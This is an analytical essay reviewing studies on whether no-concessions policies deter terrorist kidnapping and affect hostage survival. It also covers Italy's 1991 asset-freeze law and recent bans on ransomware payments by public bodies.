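*Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (Brandt, George and Sandler, 2016) compares three groups of countries: the United States and the United Kingdom, the rest of the European Union, and ten countries that reportedly pay ransoms. Eight of the ten are also in the second group. The paper's statistical model allows the average rate of kidnapping to jump at certain dates and estimates how the rate responds to past concessions.

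They found that kidnappers' successes in negotiation led to 64% to 87% more kidnappings in 2001–2013, depending on the group of countries, and to 26% to 57% more over the whole period from 1978. An earlier study, *Hostage taking* (Brandt and Sandler, 2009), also found that past concessions generated more later kidnappings than violent endings or deaths did. *Understanding Ransom Kidnapping and Its Duration* (Detotto, McCannon and Vannini, 2012) summarises Brandt and Sandler's estimate as two or three further abductions for each concession.

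The countries' records differ less than their reputations. Jenkins (2018), in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, gives the share of cases in the 2016 study that ended in a concession by someone:

| Victims' nationality | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| United Kingdom | 10.9% | 10.4% |
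| Rest of the European Union | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Ten countries that reportedly pay | 20.2% | 23.8% |

Even for the ten countries, about three-quarters of the later cases ended without a recorded concession. At that rate, kidnapping their citizens is worthwhile if the kidnappers gain more than about 3 times as much from a concession as they lose from a refusal. For Americans, the gain would have to be more than about 8 times the loss. The difference would deter only kidnappers whose ratio of gain to loss falls between those two figures.

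Secret payments make the comparison less reliable. Many European governments deny paying ransoms, so researchers may count a secret payment as a refusal even though it encourages the kidnappers who receive it. These errors would probably make concessions look less harmful than they are. The comparison could also make concessions look more harmful than they are, because a group that is growing stronger may both take more hostages and win more concessions. Some of the later kidnappings might then have happened without the payments.

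Jenkins points out that the study also assumes kidnappers know a victim's nationality before they strike. He adds that al-Qaeda groups took some of the later victims in former French North Africa, where Europeans were easier to reach than Americans or Britons.

### What kidnappers know about American policy

The American policy of refusing hostage-takers' demands dates from March 1973, when the Palestinian group Black September took diplomats hostage in Khartoum and demanded, among other things, the release of Robert Kennedy's assassin. President Nixon told a press conference that the United States would not give in to blackmail. The kidnappers heard the news and killed two Americans and a Belgian within hours.

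Jenkins used a database of terrorist incidents that lists 356 kidnappings of Americans between 1970 and 2016. There were 78 in the 1970s, 66 in the 1980s and 118 in the 1990s, even though the data for 1993 are missing. Americans were kidnapped most often, followed by Britons (149 cases), French citizens (143) and Germans (108). The two countries with the clearest policies of refusal thus had the most kidnappings. But these are raw counts, and there may be more Americans and Britons in dangerous places. With only about eight kidnappings of Americans a year, it is also hard to distinguish the effect of a policy change from chance.

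Jenkins gives three reasons why the policy might not deter kidnappers. First, they may not know about it. Remote tribal groups or lone individuals, some of them mentally ill, carried out 18 of the kidnappings. Second, they may not believe it, since the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran in the 1980s to get hostages out of Lebanon. Third, they may not care about it, because it binds only the American government, which has generally let families, employers and other governments pay. A gang that wants cash has no reason to care who pays, and the unknown perpetrators of 118 of the kidnappings seem mostly to have been such gangs.

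Evidence from South America in the 1970s is similarly mixed. Brazil freed 15 prisoners in exchange for the American ambassador, then 40 for the German ambassador and 70 for the Swiss one. Uruguay refused such demands, but guerrillas there kept kidnapping people, often for publicity and without demanding anything. Argentina's government also refused, so guerrillas there switched to kidnapping company executives, and their ransom demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. By the mid-1970s kidnappings had declined in all three countries, which Jenkins attributes mainly to the often brutal suppression of the groups responsible.

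Jenkins thinks the evidence that concessions encourage kidnapping is stronger than the evidence that refusing deters it. Concessions could encourage kidnapping even if refusing does not deter it. A ransom gives a group money and proof that kidnapping works, whereas a no-concessions policy announced in Washington may never reach the group or may not convince it.

Some groups may not decide what they want until after they have taken a hostage. The opinion article *Four Myths About Ransoms* notes that Islamic State made no ransom demands for 17 hostages in Syria until many months after their capture. In such cases, a country's ransom policy may have had little effect on who was captured, but it could still affect who was released.

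### What happens to the hostages

Refusal looks much worse for people who have already been kidnapped. Jenkins reports two studies of this. Loertscher and Milton (2015), at the United States Military Academy at West Point, found that jihadist groups killed 47% of their American hostages and 12% of those from other Western countries. For British hostages, the figure was 32%. Mellon, Bergen and Sterman (2017), at the think tank New America, examined the cases of 1,185 Western hostages held between 2001 and 2016. Among those held by jihadists, eight in ten from the European Union went free, compared with one in three Britons and one in four Americans. Neither study found that kidnappers singled out citizens of countries that pay.

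Kidnappers have plenty of time to learn a hostage's nationality, so ignorance of it matters less for whether hostages survive than for who is kidnapped. Secret payments are also less of a problem, because they plausibly explain why more European hostages survive. The harder problem is that jihadists may kill Americans out of hostility, whatever the US policy on ransoms. Loertscher and Milton point out that jihadists view France similarly, yet release French hostages much more often.

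Whether refusing to pay saves lives depends partly on how much paying would lower the death rate among hostages. Suppose kidnappers seize 100 Americans under a policy of refusal and kill 47. Brandt and colleagues estimate that refusing spared the United States and the United Kingdom an 87% increase in kidnappings. On that estimate, conceding would have led to 187 kidnappings. If it also lowered the death rate to 12%, about 22 hostages would have died, so refusing would have prevented 87 kidnappings but led to about 25 more deaths. If the kidnappers' hostility would have kept the death rate above about 25% even with payment, refusing saved lives. This rough calculation combines figures from different sets of cases and leaves out people killed with weapons that groups buy with ransoms.

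### Italy's asset freeze

Italy tried to stop families from paying ransoms. A law of March 1991 required the authorities to freeze the assets of a kidnap victim and the victim's close relatives, which individual magistrates had previously done at their discretion. It also restricted kidnap insurance. Freezing assets is closer to Schelling's devices than an announcement is, because it removes the target's ability to concede. Kidnappers were also likely to know about the law, since it was public and national. Most of the gangs were professionals who targeted wealthy Italians, so they had little doubt about which country's rules applied.

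Kidnapping for ransom almost disappeared from Italy, but the decline started too early for the law to explain it. Barbieri and Mete (2021), in *Kidnappings by the ’Ndrangheta*, a study centred on the Calabrian mafia, count an average of 46 kidnappings a year in 1974–1984 and ten a year in 1985–1994, and most of the second period came before the law. Barbieri and Mete call the law a weak explanation and give more weight to political pressure and tougher policing. In 1990, for example, the police killed an entire gang at Luino before a planned abduction. Drug profits also drew some gangs away from kidnapping.

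Barbieri and Mete think it highly likely that ransom payments continued after 1991, some from secret state funds. Families also had a new reason not to report a kidnapping, so some of the later fall in recorded cases may be due to unreported kidnappings.

The effects on people already in captivity are unclear. The average kidnapping lasted 49 days in the 1970s, 99 in the 1980s and 74 in the 1990s. Detotto and colleagues studied the length of captivity for 134 people who survived kidnappings in Sardinia between 1960 and 2010. In their basic model, the law made no detectable difference. Once they allowed for the upward trend in the length of captivity, a kidnapping after the law was about three times as likely to end on any given day as one before it.

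That second estimate depends on fewer than 20 cases from after the law, and on the assumption that captivity would have kept getting longer without it. The later cases fall into two clusters, one lasting a few days at most and the other averaging about 200 days. Detotto and colleagues suggest that some families paid before the authorities could act, while others needed longer to raise money through friends. They report that the law made very short kidnappings more common, but their estimate of this effect is practically zero, with a standard error about 70 times larger, so it is very weak evidence for the claim.

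Because the study covers only survivors, it can't show whether the law led kidnappers to kill more hostages. Barbieri and Mete compare the outcomes of 654 Italian kidnappings, 79 of which ended in the victim's death. They see no marked change in the death rate over time apart from a brief rise in 1989. *Evidence of marginal deterrence* (Detotto, McCannon and Vannini, 2015) found that deaths became more common when Italy raised the penalty for kidnapping, which left kidnappers with less to lose by killing, and that the trend reversed when Italy later raised the penalty for murdering a hostage. *Ransom Kidnapping* (2019), by the same three researchers, concludes that limiting a family's ability to pay makes kidnapping less frequent but may affect how long captivity lasts and how many victims die.

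### Bans on ransomware payments

Similar policies now apply to ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that attackers can sell the victim the key. Many attackers also steal data and threaten to publish it.

A ransomware attack can cost very little compared with the ransom, so attacks can stay profitable even when most victims refuse to pay. Suppose an attack costs $10,000 and the ransom is $500,000. The attacker gains $490,000 when a victim pays and loses $10,000 when one refuses, so it breaks even only when 98% refuse. Victims are unlikely to reach that rate on their own, because each one that refuses loses its files while most of the benefit goes to future targets. A legal ban on paying ransoms can overcome this if victims obey it.

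Existing bans cover only some victims. North Carolina passed a law in 2021 that bars state agencies and local governments from paying ransomware attackers or communicating with them. Florida banned payments by state agencies, counties and municipalities in 2022. In July 2025 the British government said it would go ahead with a ban for public bodies and operators of critical national infrastructure. Under its plan, other businesses could still pay but would have to notify the authorities first.

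A partial ban works only if attackers take it into account when choosing victims. Suppose they strike at random, one target in five obeys a ban, and half of the others pay. The overall refusal rate is then 60%, far below 98%, so attacks remain very profitable and the ban only stops the targets it covers from buying back their files. If attackers choose their victims, a ban can protect the public bodies it covers, but it may shift attacks to private firms, as happened with Argentina's executives. In either case, a hospital without good backups could be worse off under a ban once an attack succeeds.

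Data from two American states can't show much about how large these effects are. Attackers who search the internet for vulnerable systems may not know whose network they have entered, at least at first, and may never have heard of the state's law. Comparing attacks before and after a ban would also mix its effect with national trends in ransomware. A public body that paid illegally would have a strong reason to hide both the payment and the attack.
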